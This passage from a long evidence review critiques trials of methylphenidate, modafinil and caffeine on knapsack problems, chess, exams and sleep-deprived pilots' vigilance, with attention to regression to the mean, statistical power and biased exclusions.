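They come from a statistical model that estimates how far each person deviates from the group. In the text, Bowman and colleagues treat these deviations as a person's productivity on placebo and on each drug. But a figure caption describes them as deviations in "average productivity and impact of drugs". If "impact" means the change from placebo, the −0.43 shows only that people who were more productive on placebo lost more than others did, and they could still have been more productive than the others on the drug.

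The two readings of the fitted line for methylphenidate, which has a slope of −0.13, give very different results. If the line predicts productivity on the drug, someone whose productivity on placebo is 0.010 above average would end up 0.0013 below average. If it predicts the change from placebo, the same person would lose 0.0013 more than the average person and still be 0.0087 above average.

A negative correlation between starting level and change also arises by chance. The change is the drug score minus the placebo score, so a lucky placebo session raises the starting level and lowers the change by the same amount. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, demonstrate this with random numbers. They generated 50 pairs of unrelated "before" and "after" scores, and the correlation between the first score and the change was −0.67.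 When the two scores have the same spread and correlate at r, the expected value is

−√((1 − r) / 2)

At r = 0.70 this is −0.39, and the three published correlations average −0.40. The match may be a coincidence, because the true r for this task could be quite different. But the calculation shows that correlations of this size are not necessarily evidence about the drugs.

Bowman and colleagues' model is more sophisticated than subtraction, and the 16 attempts in each session help average out luck on individual problems. But each person had only one placebo session, so no model can separate a good day from real ability. Lega and colleagues also warn that models of this type still have the bias if the analyst codes the two conditions as 0 and 1 instead of −0.5 and +0.5.

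The productivity measure can also shrink the differences between people when a drug only adds moves. Suppose two people both reach 97% of the maximum value, one in 10 moves and the other in 30, and a drug makes each of them take six more moves without changing their answers. The first person's productivity falls from 0.097 to 0.061, and the second's from 0.032 to 0.027. The gap between them nearly halves, although neither is thinking any worse. Bowman and colleagues did find that the differences between people shrank on the drugs.

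Some of the other results are odd under either interpretation. People's results on methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine were negatively correlated, even though the two drugs act in similar ways. Their results on modafinil and dextroamphetamine correlated at +0.70. A sample of 40 people may be too small to estimate these correlations reliably.

The researchers have described the pattern in different ways. In a 2022 conference talk reported by The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, Coghill said that the drugs "cause a regression to the mean" and that the pattern did not appear with dextroamphetamine. In *‘Smart drugs’ make you worse at solving complex problems, new study finds*, an article for general readers, Bowman wrote that people who did above average on placebo were much more likely to get worse on the drugs than people who did poorly. This is a weaker claim than a reversal, and regression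 to the mean could produce this difference.

The most productive people probably lost the most productivity, partly because of how the measure works. The trial does not establish that they fell below average, let alone that drugs make the best problem-solvers the worst. Some theories of dopamine predict that strong performers would lose more, so the idea deserves a better test. The data are public, and plotting each person's average productivity on placebo against their average on each drug would show whether their rankings really changed. A future trial could include two placebo sessions to measure how much rankings change without any drug.

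### How far the results apply

Each person took each drug only once, at a dose near the top of the range that doctors prescribe. Lower doses might disturb thinking less. The researchers also excluded anyone who had taken psychiatric drugs before, so the participants had no chance to get used to the effects. A regular user might learn to recognise the urge to keep rearranging an answer and stop sooner. The trial didn't test this, or how the drugs affect older people or experts working in their own field.

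The paper lists only eight problems, so participants apparently attempted the same eight in all four sessions. This may be why they found the best answer more often than Murawski and Bossaerts' participants did. Varying the order of the drugs stops practice from favouring any one drug, but by the last session some people may have been remembering answers instead of working them out.

Participants reached the four-minute limit in only about 1% of attempts, so working 50% longer on methylphenidate carried almost no penalty. Under a tighter limit, the same slowness could hurt their results, as it did for chess players who took stimulants and lost more games by running out of time.

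## The chess trial: slower play and more games lost on time

In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017) tested the three drugs on 39 male chess players. All three made the men think longer and lose more games by running out of time. Across all games, the men did not score significantly better on any of the drugs than on placebo. Modafinil and methylphenidate seemed to help only after the researchers adjusted for playing time or left out the games lost on time, and neither step leaves a fair comparison.

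### The players and the games

Before this trial, there was almost no direct evidence on drugs and chess. In *Mind sports and doping*, de Hon and Hartgens describe a literature search they did for the Dutch government in 1999 and 2000. They found one relevant study, which had six volunteers and mixed results.

Franke and colleagues ran a double-blind crossover trial in which each man played chess on four days. According to *The influence of stimulants on performance when playing chess*, a press release from Mainz University Medical Center, which ran the trial, the men played twenty games a day in two sessions. The doses, each given twice a day, were 200 mg of modafinil, 20 mg of methylphenidate or 200 mg of caffeine.

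The opponent was Fritz 12, a commercial chess program set to each man's strength. The player had 15 minutes for all his moves and the program had six (McClain, 2017, *Proven*). A player whose time runs out loses, however good his position. A win counts as one point and a draw as half, so a player should score about 50% against an equal opponent, and the men did so on placebo. That left plenty of room for a drug to raise or lower their scores.

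These were good club players. Loria, in *A new study reveals that certain drugs may make you smarter*, puts their average age at 37, their average IQ at about 128 and their average rating in the 1670s, well above a novice but short of an expert. (Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which the best human player has about 2,840.)

### Results with and without the games lost on time

The men used an average of 7 minutes 17 seconds of thinking time per game on placebo and 9 minutes 13 seconds on the drugs, according to *This is Your Chess on Ritalin*, a Learning & the Brain article for teachers. Both averages are well under the 15-minute limit, but some games ran much longer than others. The men lost 183 of the 3,059 games analyzed (6%) on time. Time trouble was worst for players who already managed the clock badly.

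*Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (Mihailov and Savulescu, 2018) reports that over all 3,059 games, the men scored 3 to 4 percentage points more on the drugs than on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant. Loria describes the same gain as 6–8%, which is its size relative to the 50% placebo score.

The drugs may still have had an effect. With about 765 games per condition, the standard error of the difference between a drug and placebo is roughly 2.5 points, assuming the games are independent. The data therefore fit anything from a loss of one or two points to a gain of eight or nine. The true uncertainty is larger if a drug helps some players and hurts others.

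The other analyses gave bigger gains. To compare them, it helps to convert scores into Elo points. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Analysis | Gain over placebo | Approximate Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| All games, all three drugs | 3 to 4 points, not significant | 21 to 28 |
| Without games lost on time or the five worst time managers, modafinil and methylphenidate | about 5 points | 35 |
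| Adjusted for slower play, modafinil | 7 to 8 points | 49 to 56 |

The last row is the source of the widely quoted claim that modafinil improves chess by 15%. McClain's corresponding figures for methylphenidate and caffeine are 13% and 9%. These are also relative gains, so 15% means a score of 50% became 57% or 58%.

ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the society whose journal published the trial, compares the five-point gain to having the white pieces in every game and says it would lift a player from 5,000th in the world to 3,500th. Nobody near that level took part, so the ranking estimate assumes that players much stronger than the participants would benefit equally.

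The trial also doesn't show that the prescription drugs work better than caffeine. After the researchers excluded games lost on time, the gain was statistically significant for modafinil and methylphenidate but not for caffeine. This doesn't establish that either drug's gain was significantly larger than caffeine's. Mihailov and Savulescu note that over all games, caffeine did as well as modafinil and slightly better than methylphenidate.

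### What leaving out those games does to the comparison

Random order makes the drug days and placebo days comparable, as long as the analysis keeps every game. Leaving out the games lost on time breaks this, because the drugs themselves changed how many there were. Suppose a man plays 100 games on placebo and 100 on a drug, with no draws:

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 50 | 50 |
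| Games lost on the board | 47 | 43 |
| Games lost on time | 3 | 7 |
| Score over all games | 50% | 50% |
| Score without games lost on time | 51.5% | 53.8% |

The numbers are invented but fit the trial's overall rate of 6%. He wins no extra games on the drug, but he appears to gain 2.2 points.

Such a pattern has two possible explanations. The drug may have improved his moves, but losses on time cancelled the benefit. Or he may have thought for so long in four lost positions that his time ran out, whereas on placebo he would have played on quickly and been checkmated. In that case, excluding games lost on time removes those four defeats from the drug's record, while the equivalent defeats still count against placebo. The scores alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

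In the trial, the estimated gain rose from 3 or 4 points to about 5, and the exclusion alone could have produced that increase. Five points is also only about two standard errors. So the significant result adds little to the weak one from all the games.

If the men tended to run out of time in positions they were winning, leaving those games out would instead understate the benefit. A chess engine could settle this by evaluating the final position of each of those games. It could also grade every move, which would measure the quality of play much more directly than the result does.

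Adjusting for how long each game lasted has a similar flaw. A nine-minute game was typical on the drugs but slow, and probably difficult, on placebo. Matching games by length therefore compares ordinary games on a drug with unusually hard games on placebo, which favours the drug.

The researchers did not specify any of these analyses in the trial's registration, at least in the version reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cognitive Hyper-performance*. They predicted only that the substances would "change" the players' results. Klaus Lieb, one of the lead investigators, told McClain that the team had expected no benefit, so there is no reason to suspect them of looking for one. But they needed the adjustments because the drugs had slowed the players, which they had not expected either.

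Many chess players objected as soon as the results came out. One reader of McClain's article compared the exclusion to a study of long-distance running that leaves out runners who don't finish.

### Could players learn to manage the clock?

Lieb thinks the games were too short and that future trials should use longer ones. This is reasonable, because each man took each drug on only one day and had learned to pace himself without modafinil or methylphenidate. With practice, he might notice that he was playing slowly and speed up when he needed to. His results might then look more like those of the games that finished in time.

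Speeding up helps only if the player keeps the drug's benefit when he does. Franke and colleagues conclude that the drugs make players more able or more willing to spend time on a decision, rather than improving how well they think per minute. If that is right, a player who returns to his normal pace loses whatever benefit the drug gave him.

Most of the men had time to spare, since on placebo they used less than half of it on average. They would do best to think longer in most games and watch the clock in the rest. The slowest players had no spare time. Longer games would help them only if they didn't use up all the extra minutes too, and a player who takes 25% longer over every move can run short of time even in a two-hour game.

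It's also unclear whether players need a drug to slow down. The extra thinking came in the middle of the game, between moves 11 and 25. Mihailov and Savulescu suggest that the drugs mainly helped players resist the urge to reply at once, which coaches already teach beginners to do. Learning & the Brain asks whether people could get the same benefit by choosing to take more time. A trial could test this by telling some players on placebo to use about nine minutes per game. If they scored as well as players on modafinil, the drug would have no advantage over the instruction.

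### Why longer thinking might help in chess but not with the knapsack

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' trial also took longer on methylphenidate, but their success rate fell by about four percentage points, while the chess players' scores rose by three or four. Neither change was statistically significant, so the two trials may disagree less than they appear to. Still, the ranges of effects consistent with each trial's data overlap only a little, and there are plausible reasons for a real difference.

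One difference between chess and the knapsack problems is how much useful thinking people had left undone. The chess players were moving quickly, with half their time unused. On the knapsack problems, people without drugs already tended to keep searching long after they had stopped making progress, so another half a minute of rearranging was less useful. Careless moves also matter more in chess, where a single blunder can lose the game and a second look will often catch it. A poor choice in the knapsack does little harm because people can take the item out again.

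Expertise may matter too. A club player has seen thousands of positions and knows which moves are worth checking, while the knapsack participants were new to their task and had no such experience to guide a longer search. But the drugs wouldn't necessarily help the best players most. Mihailov and Savulescu point out that elite players already know how to divide their time. Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020) compared professionals' moves with those of chess engines and found that faster decisions differed from the engine's choice more often but were associated with better performance. Experts may move fast when they recognise what to do, and a drug that slowed them then would not help.

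Time limits can't explain why the chess trial had a better result than the knapsack trial. They hurt the chess players and hardly affected the knapsack participants, so if they were the main factor, the chess trial would have had the worse result.

Part of the gain in the chess trial may have come from the drugs restoring performance that players lost as they tired during the day. Twenty games took nearly two and a half hours of thinking on placebo and about three on the drugs, plus the chess program's time. In ECNP's press release, the psychiatrist David Nutt says stimulants have long been known to reduce the effects of fatigue on attention. Comparing the first few games of each day with the last few would help to show how much of the gain came from reduced fatigue.

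### Anti-doping rules in chess

The World Chess Federation (FIDE) has tested top players for drugs since 1999. McClain writes that it began testing to meet the conditions for Olympic recognition, not because it thought chess had a drug problem. The rules that Mihailov and Savulescu describe ban amphetamine, methylphenidate, modafinil and ephedrine. They allow caffeine, though the authorities monitor its use.

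Many players resented the drug tests. The German grandmaster Robert Hübner refused to play for the national team after the tests began, because he thought no drug could usefully improve chess. In 2008 Vassily Ivanchuk, then third in the world rankings, lost a game at the Chess Olympiad in Dresden and stormed off without giving a urine sample. Officials at first treated this as a positive test, and he faced a two-year ban, but he eventually received no penalty.

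In *Doping im Schachsport* (2026), a review of doping in chess, Wessendorf knows of no player who has tested positive for a stimulant, but there are few tests. At a German championship event in 2022, testers took nine urine samples across three tournaments. The only positive result at the German championships, in 2017, was for a blood pressure drug that can mask other substances, and the player had a medical reason to take it.

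Surveys suggest that some players use stimulants. Franke and colleagues questioned more than 7,000 players with a randomised response technique, in which chance decides whether a person answers the sensitive question or a harmless one. This lets researchers estimate the overall rate without knowing who has used drugs. They estimated that 8.9% had at some time used prescription or illegal drugs to play better, while an ordinary anonymous questionnaire gave 3.5%. In a later survey of 1,924 German club players, the figure for 2023 was 5.1%.

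The Mainz researchers want more testing. Mihailov and Savulescu think a ban is premature, because the only trial used amateurs and found modest effects, with no clear advantage for modafinil over legal caffeine. They are right that the trial is weak evidence of an unfair advantage, though sports authorities can also ban a drug because it is dangerous.

Wessendorf interprets the trial as showing that players won 3.1–5.9% more games on the drugs, which is worth half a point at best over a nine-round tournament. Cheating with a computer is a far bigger threat. The leading chess programs run on a phone and have ratings of about 3,400, so by the Elo formula they would score about 96% against the best human player.

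## Studying and sitting an exam on methylphenidate

Many students take methylphenidate hoping for better exam results, but earlier trials had tested only separate abilities, such as recalling a list. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) describes the first trial to use an exam. Students who took the drug scored slightly higher on average than those on placebo, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to distinguish a useful gain from none.

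### Learning, consolidation and retrieval

A drug could affect memory at three stages. A person takes in new information during learning, the brain stabilises it over the following hours and days during consolidation, and the person recalls it during retrieval.

Wagner, van Buuren and colleagues (2016), in *Methylphenidate during early consolidation affects long-term associative memory retrieval*, explain why a stimulant might help with consolidation. In rodents, learning changes synapses, but the change lasts only if the cells also make certain proteins, and making them depends on dopamine and noradrenaline. Blocking these two messengers after learning prevents long-term memories from forming but leaves immediate memory intact. Methylphenidate raises levels of both, and in some trials people who took it before learning a word list recalled more words when tested later, but not when tested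 immediately.

Those trials can't show which stage improved. The body takes two to three hours to eliminate half a dose, so a capsule taken before learning is still active during early consolidation, and people may also have paid more attention to the words. To test consolidation separately, Wagner and colleagues gave 53 men either 20 mg or a placebo after the men had learned the positions of 64 objects on a grid. Three days later, the men on the drug remembered no more than the others. With about 26 men per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that the drug works through consolidation alone.

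Much less is known about methylphenidate's effect on retrieval. Sambeth and colleagues knew of no human study that had given the drug specifically before retrieval. The drug might also help during an exam without affecting memory, by making a tired or bored student more alert.

Better recall may not raise exam marks much, so we can't predict the drug's effect on exam results from the average gain of 0.43 on recall tests. In a word-list test, people only have to remember the words, which are usually unrelated. An exam question may require students to combine several facts from a text and apply them to a new case, which they can get wrong even if they remember every fact.

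### The exam trial

Sambeth and colleagues recruited 75 healthy students without ADHD, whose average age was 23. The students had 35 minutes to study four short texts, on naval warfare in the Second World War, Norse settlements, communication between cultures, and alcohol and sleep. They took an exam on the texts 24 hours later.

In the double-blind trial, participants took a capsule each day, 80 minutes before starting. One group had 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying and a placebo before the exam, a second had the reverse, and a third had a placebo both times. Heart rate and blood pressure changed on the expected days, which confirms that the drug was active.

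The exam had 60 questions. Half of the 48 multiple-choice questions asked for facts, such as the year in which German submarines reached American coastal waters. The other half required inference, such as working out the most likely profession of the first Norse person to arrive in Finland. The 12 open questions also tested understanding and were worth two points each, making the maximum score 72.

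| Average score | Placebo both days (25 students) | Drug before studying (24) | Drug before the exam (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (out of 24) | 13.1 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Multiple-choice inference (out of 24) | 13.5 | 12.7 | 13.5 |
| Open questions (out of 24) | 11.2 | 11.9 | 12.8 |
| Total (out of 72) | 37.8 | 39.4 | 40.9 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. There was also no ceiling effect, since students on placebo got only about half the points. Sambeth and colleagues conclude that methylphenidate does not improve exam performance and that their result should discourage students from taking it for exams.

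### How large a benefit could the trial have missed?

The paper does not report SMDs, but its standard errors are enough to calculate them. A group's standard deviation is its standard error times the square root of its size. For total points, this is 1.75 × √25 = 8.75 on placebo and 1.63 × √26 = 8.3 in the group that had the drug before the exam. The pooled standard deviation is about 8.5, so the 3.1-point difference is an SMD of 0.36. The table gives the SMDs for all the scores, with approximate 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

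| SMD compared with placebo | Drug before studying | Drug before the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.48 (−0.09 to 1.05) | 0.48 (−0.07 to 1.04) |
| Multiple-choice inference | −0.26 (−0.82 to 0.30) | 0.00 (−0.55 to 0.55) |
| Open questions | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | 0.37 (−0.18 to 0.93) |
| Total | 0.16 (−0.40 to 0.72) | 0.36 (−0.19 to 0.92) |

The estimated gain on factual questions is slightly larger than the 0.43 that Roberts and colleagues found for recall. The gain wasn't statistically significant because the trial had little power, meaning that it had a low chance of producing a significant result even if the drug really had an effect of that size.

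With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of an SMD is about √(2/*n*), or 0.28 for groups of 25. The observed difference has to be about twice that, 0.57, to be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect were exactly 0.57, the result would fall below the threshold half the time by chance. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of a significant result, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. For groups of 25, that is 0.8, a large effect by the usual convention.

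If the true effect were 0.43, a comparison between two groups of this size would reach significance only about a third of the time, and if it were 0.2, about one time in nine. A trial would need roughly 86 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, and nearly 400 per group for 0.2. The smaller effect may be more realistic for a whole exam, which draws on many abilities that the drug may not affect. Sambeth and colleagues point to reviews of children with ADHD, in which medication improved schoolwork only modestly compared with its effect on symptoms.

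With a crossover trial, the researchers could have detected an effect of about 0.25 in the same 75 students, if scores on drug and placebo correlated at 0.70. They would have needed a new set of texts and an equally hard exam for each round.

The paper also reports Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They range from 0.025 to 0.080, so the scores were 12 to 40 times more probable if the drug had no effect than under the alternative. But these figures depend heavily on which effect sizes the alternative allows. The paper's standard method allows a wide range, including very large effects, and this counts against the alternative whenever the observed effect is modest. If the alternative is instead a true effect of 0.43, the factual scores of students who studied on the drug are about four times more probable under the alternative than under no effect. Their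 total scores are about 1.3 times more probable under no effect.

There are also reasons to doubt the apparent gain on factual questions. The combined drug groups' advantage over placebo has a p-value of about 0.06, but nobody planned this comparison in advance. Both groups were compared with the same 25 students on placebo. If those students happened to be weaker or less interested in the texts, the drug would seem to help at both stages. That would explain why the two estimates are identical, which is a little surprising if the drug mainly helps people form new memories.

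The students who studied on the drug did better on facts and slightly worse on multiple-choice inference, which is consistent with the drug improving their memory of the texts but not their understanding. The gap between the two scores differed by 2.5 points from the gap on placebo. This is probably more than two standard errors, though the exact figure depends on how closely the two scores correlate. But it is the most striking of several possible comparisons, and scores on the open questions, which also tested understanding, rose slightly. A larger trial is needed to check whether the pattern is real.

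The pass rates add little, partly because the published numbers are inconsistent. The pass mark was 5.5 out of 10, and the average grades were 6.4 on placebo, 6.6 with the drug before studying and 7.0 with the drug before the exam. If grades followed a bell curve, about 18, 18 and 22 students should have passed, but the paper reports only 10, 10 and 15. It also lists 12 fails alongside the 15 passes, which makes 27 students in a group of 26. Dividing total points by 7.2 to get a grade out of 10 gives averages of 5.3, 5.5 and 5.7, which fit the pass counts much better. The error may therefore be in the printed grades, and it doesn't affect the comparison of points.

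### Differences from a real exam

The trial fixed the study time at 35 minutes, which may have removed the main way a stimulant could help. In the knapsack and chess trials, people on methylphenidate chose to spend longer on each problem. A student who takes it at home might study for five hours instead of three and learn more, even if the drug did nothing for memory. Students preparing for a real exam also have more at stake than those in the trial, who knew that the result would not count towards their degree.

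No group took the drug on both days, as some students presumably do. This could matter if memory is state-dependent, meaning that people remember better in the drug state in which they learned. Students who studied on methylphenidate would then remember less in an exam taken without it. Earlier studies of state-dependence in people had mixed results. *Amphetamine Fails to Alter Cued Recollection of Emotional Images* (Weafer, Gallo and de Wit, 2014) tested it in 80 volunteers, who took 20 mg of amphetamine before viewing pictures, before a memory test two days later, before both or before neither. Their accuracy was almost the same whether the two drug states matched (0.63) or differed (0.64), so the lack of a group that took methylphenidate on both days probably did not hide a large benefit.

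Students often prepare for exams on too little sleep. Mommaerts, Beerens and colleagues imitated this in *Influence of methylphenidate treatment assumptions on cognitive function in healthy young adults* (2013) by keeping 21 students awake until two in the morning and waking them at six. The students then took 20 mg of methylphenidate or a placebo and memorised 200 words. The drug made no significant difference, though with only 10 or 11 students per group this is weak evidence.

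The students' scores were more closely related to what they believed they had taken. A day later, those who thought they had taken methylphenidate recalled 54% of the words, while those who thought they had taken a placebo recalled 34%. Mommaerts and colleagues interpret this as a placebo effect. However, they asked the students after the first full recall test which they thought they had taken, so students who felt they had done well may have concluded they were on the drug. When the researchers asked again after the test an hour later, the answers no longer significantly predicted scores.

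A stimulant can also disrupt a student's sleep. In Ballard, Weafer and colleagues' *Effects of Acute Methamphetamine on Emotional Memory Formation in Humans* (2015), half the volunteers slept badly after the higher dose of methamphetamine, and this affected their memory for pictures two days later.

### Grades of students who use stimulants

Students who take stimulants without a prescription tend to have lower grades than those who don't. *Misuse of Prescription Stimulant Medication Among College Students* (2014), a review of 30 studies, cites average grades of 3.16 for users and 3.28 for non-users, on the American scale that usually runs to 4. In a survey, *Nonmedical Use of Stimulants Is Associated With Riskier Sexual Practices*, 19.7% of current users averaged below 3.0, compared with 10.0% of students who had never used the drugs.

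This doesn't mean that stimulants lower grades, because users differ from non-users in many other ways that affect their marks (confounding). A meta-analysis by Benson, Flory and colleagues (2015), *Misuse of Stimulant Medication Among College Students*, found that users had more ADHD symptoms and alcohol problems, and used more cannabis. The Center on Young Adult Health and Development's *Dispelling the myth of "smart drugs"* describes how these problems may lead to stimulant use. In a four-year study of 984 students, those whose cannabis or alcohol problems grew skipped more classes. Their grades fell, and they were more likely to take stimulants for studying. Amelia Arria, who directs the centre, told Times Higher Education in *'Study drugs' fail to help students boost grades* (2017) that students turn to stimulants when they are already struggling. If so, low grades lead to stimulant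 use rather than result from it.

*Nonmedical Use of Prescription Stimulants Among US High School Students* used a survey of 15,098 students in their final year of school. Those who took stimulants for reasons other than studying had lower grades than non-users, while those who took them only to study had grades similar to those of non-users. Only about 58 students were in the study-only group, so the survey could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

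Following the same students over time removes some of the confounding. Arria and colleagues did this with 898 undergraduates without ADHD (Center on Young Adult Health and Development, *Do college students improve their grades by using prescription stimulants nonmedically?*, 2017). After adjusting for sex and second-year grades, they found no significant relation between stimulant use and the change in grades between the second and third years. Grades rose slightly but significantly among students who never used stimulants, and did not change significantly among those who used them in either year or both.

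This doesn't show that abstainers improved more than users. The same small rise could be statistically significant among about 618 abstainers but not among the 78 students who started using stimulants in the third year.

Adjusting for earlier grades can't account for what changed between the two years. A student may have started taking stimulants because their courses got harder or because they were drinking more. HECAOD's *Do college students improve their grades by using prescription stimulants nonmedically?*, a summary by a drug-prevention centre at Ohio State University, acknowledges that the drugs may have prevented a fall in grades. The study can't rule this out, because nobody knows what the users' grades would have been without the drugs.

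Yearly averages are also an insensitive measure of the effect of a drug that many students take only occasionally. *Adverse events and safety concerns among university students who misused stimulants*, a survey in Brazil, found that 47% of users took stimulants daily and 46% sporadically. Suppose a drug raises exam scores by 0.2 standard deviations and students' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 grade points. A student who took it for every exam would gain 0.1 points, less than the 0.12-point gap between users and non-users in the survey discussed earlier. A student who took it for one exam in five would gain 0.02 points, too little for any study of this kind to detect.

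In *The relationship between nonmedical use of prescription stimulants, executive functioning and academic outcomes*, Munro, Weyandt and colleagues (2017) looked for a benefit among students with weak executive functions, who used stimulants more than other students did. If the drugs made up for the weakness, executive functioning should have been less closely related to grades among users than among non-users. They found no such difference, but this comparison is confounded in the same way as the others. A trial that randomly assigned students to methylphenidate or placebo for a whole term would avoid the problem, but it would mean giving healthy people a prescription stimulant for months.

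## Caffeine and modafinil after lost sleep

Caffeine and modafinil help people who have missed a night's sleep much more than people who are rested. In a recent trial with young pilots, modafinil restored between two thirds and four fifths of the reaction speed they lost overnight. The evidence that the two drugs also restore reasoning and judgement is weaker. They seem to help least with tasks that need precision, such as shooting and surgery.

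### What a night without sleep does

*Sleep deprivation* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two processes that a sleepless night disturbs. Sleep pressure rises with every hour awake, partly because adenosine builds up, and only sleep lowers it. The body clock also reduces alertness at night, and its low point starts at about 2 a.m. Someone who got up at 7 a.m. and is still working at 4 a.m. the next day is affected by both.

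Lost sleep affects attention most visibly. Researchers usually measure attention with the psychomotor vigilance task, a ten-minute test in which people press a key each time a signal appears at an unpredictable moment. Sleepy people respond almost normally to most signals but respond very late to some or miss them entirely. A response that takes more than half a second counts as a lapse.

Sleep loss also impairs working memory, inhibitory control and the ability to switch between tasks. Poor attention doesn't fully explain these effects, according to *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), because some people stay alert but lose other abilities. Sleep loss can also impair judgement. *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues, 2022) describes an Air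 India Express crash that killed 158 of the 166 people on board. The captain had slept through more than 90 minutes of a two-hour flight, and investigators listed sleepiness and impaired judgement among the contributing factors.

Caffeine counters sleepiness by blocking adenosine, while modafinil acts partly through dopamine. Caffeine peaks in the blood within two hours and has a half-life of four to six hours. Modafinil takes two to four hours to peak and has a half-life of 12 to 15 hours.

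### Student pilots awake for 24 hours

Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025), in *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, ran a crossover trial with 11 Belgian military student pilots, whose average age was 21. Each pilot stayed up on two nights, with ten days between them, and could sleep from 8.30 the next morning. They took 200 mg of modafinil at 8 p.m. and again at 4 a.m. on one night, and a placebo at the same times on the other. Because of Covid restrictions, they did everything at home while a doctor supervised by video.

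The table shows their average results. Sleepiness is the pilots' own rating from 0 to 100.

| Time | Reaction time in ms, placebo / modafinil | Lapses, placebo / modafinil | Sleepiness, placebo / modafinil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. (before the drug) | 326 / 322 | 3 / 2 | 16 / 14 |
| 8 p.m. (first dose) | 336 / 318 | 4 / 1 | 16 / 21 |
| Midnight | 352 / 323 | 5 / 2 | 26 / 18 |
| 2 a.m. | 368 / 330 | 9 / 2 | 37 / 21 |
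| 4 a.m. (second dose) | 383 / 333 | 12 / 3 | 36 / 20 |
| 6 a.m. | 379 / 338 | 13 / 3 | 34 / 23 |
| 8 a.m. | 372 / 335 | 9 / 3 | 34 / 26 |
| Noon | 348 / 330 | 4 / 2 | 21 / 32 |
| 4 p.m. | 353 / 327 | 7 / 2 | 17 / 27 |

Each test had about 100 signals, so at 4 a.m. on placebo the pilots missed or responded late to roughly one in eight. These slow responses account for much of the rise in the average response time. Among responses that took between 200 and 400 milliseconds, the average rose by only 24 milliseconds between 10 a.m. and 4 a.m., compared with 57 milliseconds for all responses.

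On modafinil, the average for all responses rose by only 11 milliseconds over the same period, so the drug seems to have recovered about 80% of the lost speed. This probably overstates the effect a little, because at 8 p.m., when the pilots had only just taken the first tablets, they were already 18 milliseconds faster on the modafinil day. If we start from the 8 p.m. scores instead, reaction times rose by 47 milliseconds on placebo and 15 on modafinil, a recovery of about two thirds.

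The difference at 4 a.m. is an SMD of about 0.8, a large effect. In rested people, Roberts and colleagues found no benefit from modafinil on sustained attention (−0.13). Expectations may have contributed to the pilots' results, since all 11 correctly identified which night they had taken modafinil. The researchers had tried to limit this by telling them the placebo was slow-release caffeine.

The next day, the pilots felt sleepier after modafinil than after placebo, both at noon and at 4 p.m., but at 4 p.m. they still reacted faster. So how sleepy someone feels is a poor guide to how fast they will react.

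### Did modafinil help the same pilots all night?

Some pilots gained much more from modafinil than others. To measure how stable these differences were, Van Cutsem and colleagues subtracted each pilot's reaction time on modafinil from their time on placebo, separately for each test. They then calculated an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

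The intraclass correlation (ICC) for reaction time was 1,720 / (1,720 + 189), or 0.90. The benefit had a standard deviation of about 41 milliseconds between pilots, but only about 14 milliseconds between tests of the same pilot. A pilot who gained a lot at midnight usually gained a lot at six in the morning too. The ICC for sleepiness was only 0.19.

Each pilot had only one night on placebo and one on modafinil, so the ICC of 0.90 does not show that the drug would help the same pilots on another night. A pilot who was already tired at the start of the placebo night would have been slow in every test and would have looked like a strong responder to modafinil all night. The 18-millisecond gap at 8 p.m. suggests that the two days differed for reasons other than the drug. Van Cutsem and colleagues cite earlier research in which individual responses were repeatable, and recommend that future trials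 give each person both treatments more than once.

Even a repeatable difference may have more to do with sleep loss than with the drug, because a pilot whose reactions hardly slow overnight has little to regain. *Comparison of effects of modafinil and caffeine on fatigue-vulnerable and fatigue-resistant aircrew* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the Dutch air force trial, is consistent with this. According to Van Cutsem and colleagues, people more vulnerable to fatigue seemed to benefit more from modafinil.

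Four of the Belgian pilots also took a genetic test. The COMT gene affects how the brain breaks down dopamine, and two of the four had a variant that should have made modafinil less useful to them. Those two improved by an average of 79 milliseconds, while the other two improved by 13. With two people in each group, this difference could easily be chance, and Van Cutsem and colleagues advise against using genetic tests to decide who should take the drug.

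### Could the pilots judge their own performance?

Before each vigilance test, the pilots predicted how well they would do, and afterwards they rated how well they had done. On placebo, the correlation with their actual reaction times was −0.35 for predictions and −0.47 for ratings afterwards (negative because a shorter reaction time is better). On modafinil, neither correlation was significant.

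A weak correlation shows only that people's ratings of their performance didn't track their actual performance closely. The ratings could be too high, too low or right on average. The correlation therefore doesn't establish Van Cutsem and colleagues' conclusion that the pilots overestimated themselves on modafinil, as people had in some earlier trials.

The pilots also had less to notice on modafinil, because their performance changed less, as Van Cutsem and colleagues acknowledge. The standard deviation of all the reaction times was about 60 milliseconds on placebo and 36 on modafinil. If the pilots judged themselves equally well on both nights, this narrower range alone would weaken the correlations to about −0.22 and −0.31. A trial with 11 people could easily miss correlations of that size.

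The pilots also said at each test whether they felt safe to fly. Seven felt unsafe at least once on placebo, and four did on modafinil. They may have been right to feel safer on modafinil, since their reactions were faster, but nobody tested their flying.

### Modafinil compared with caffeine

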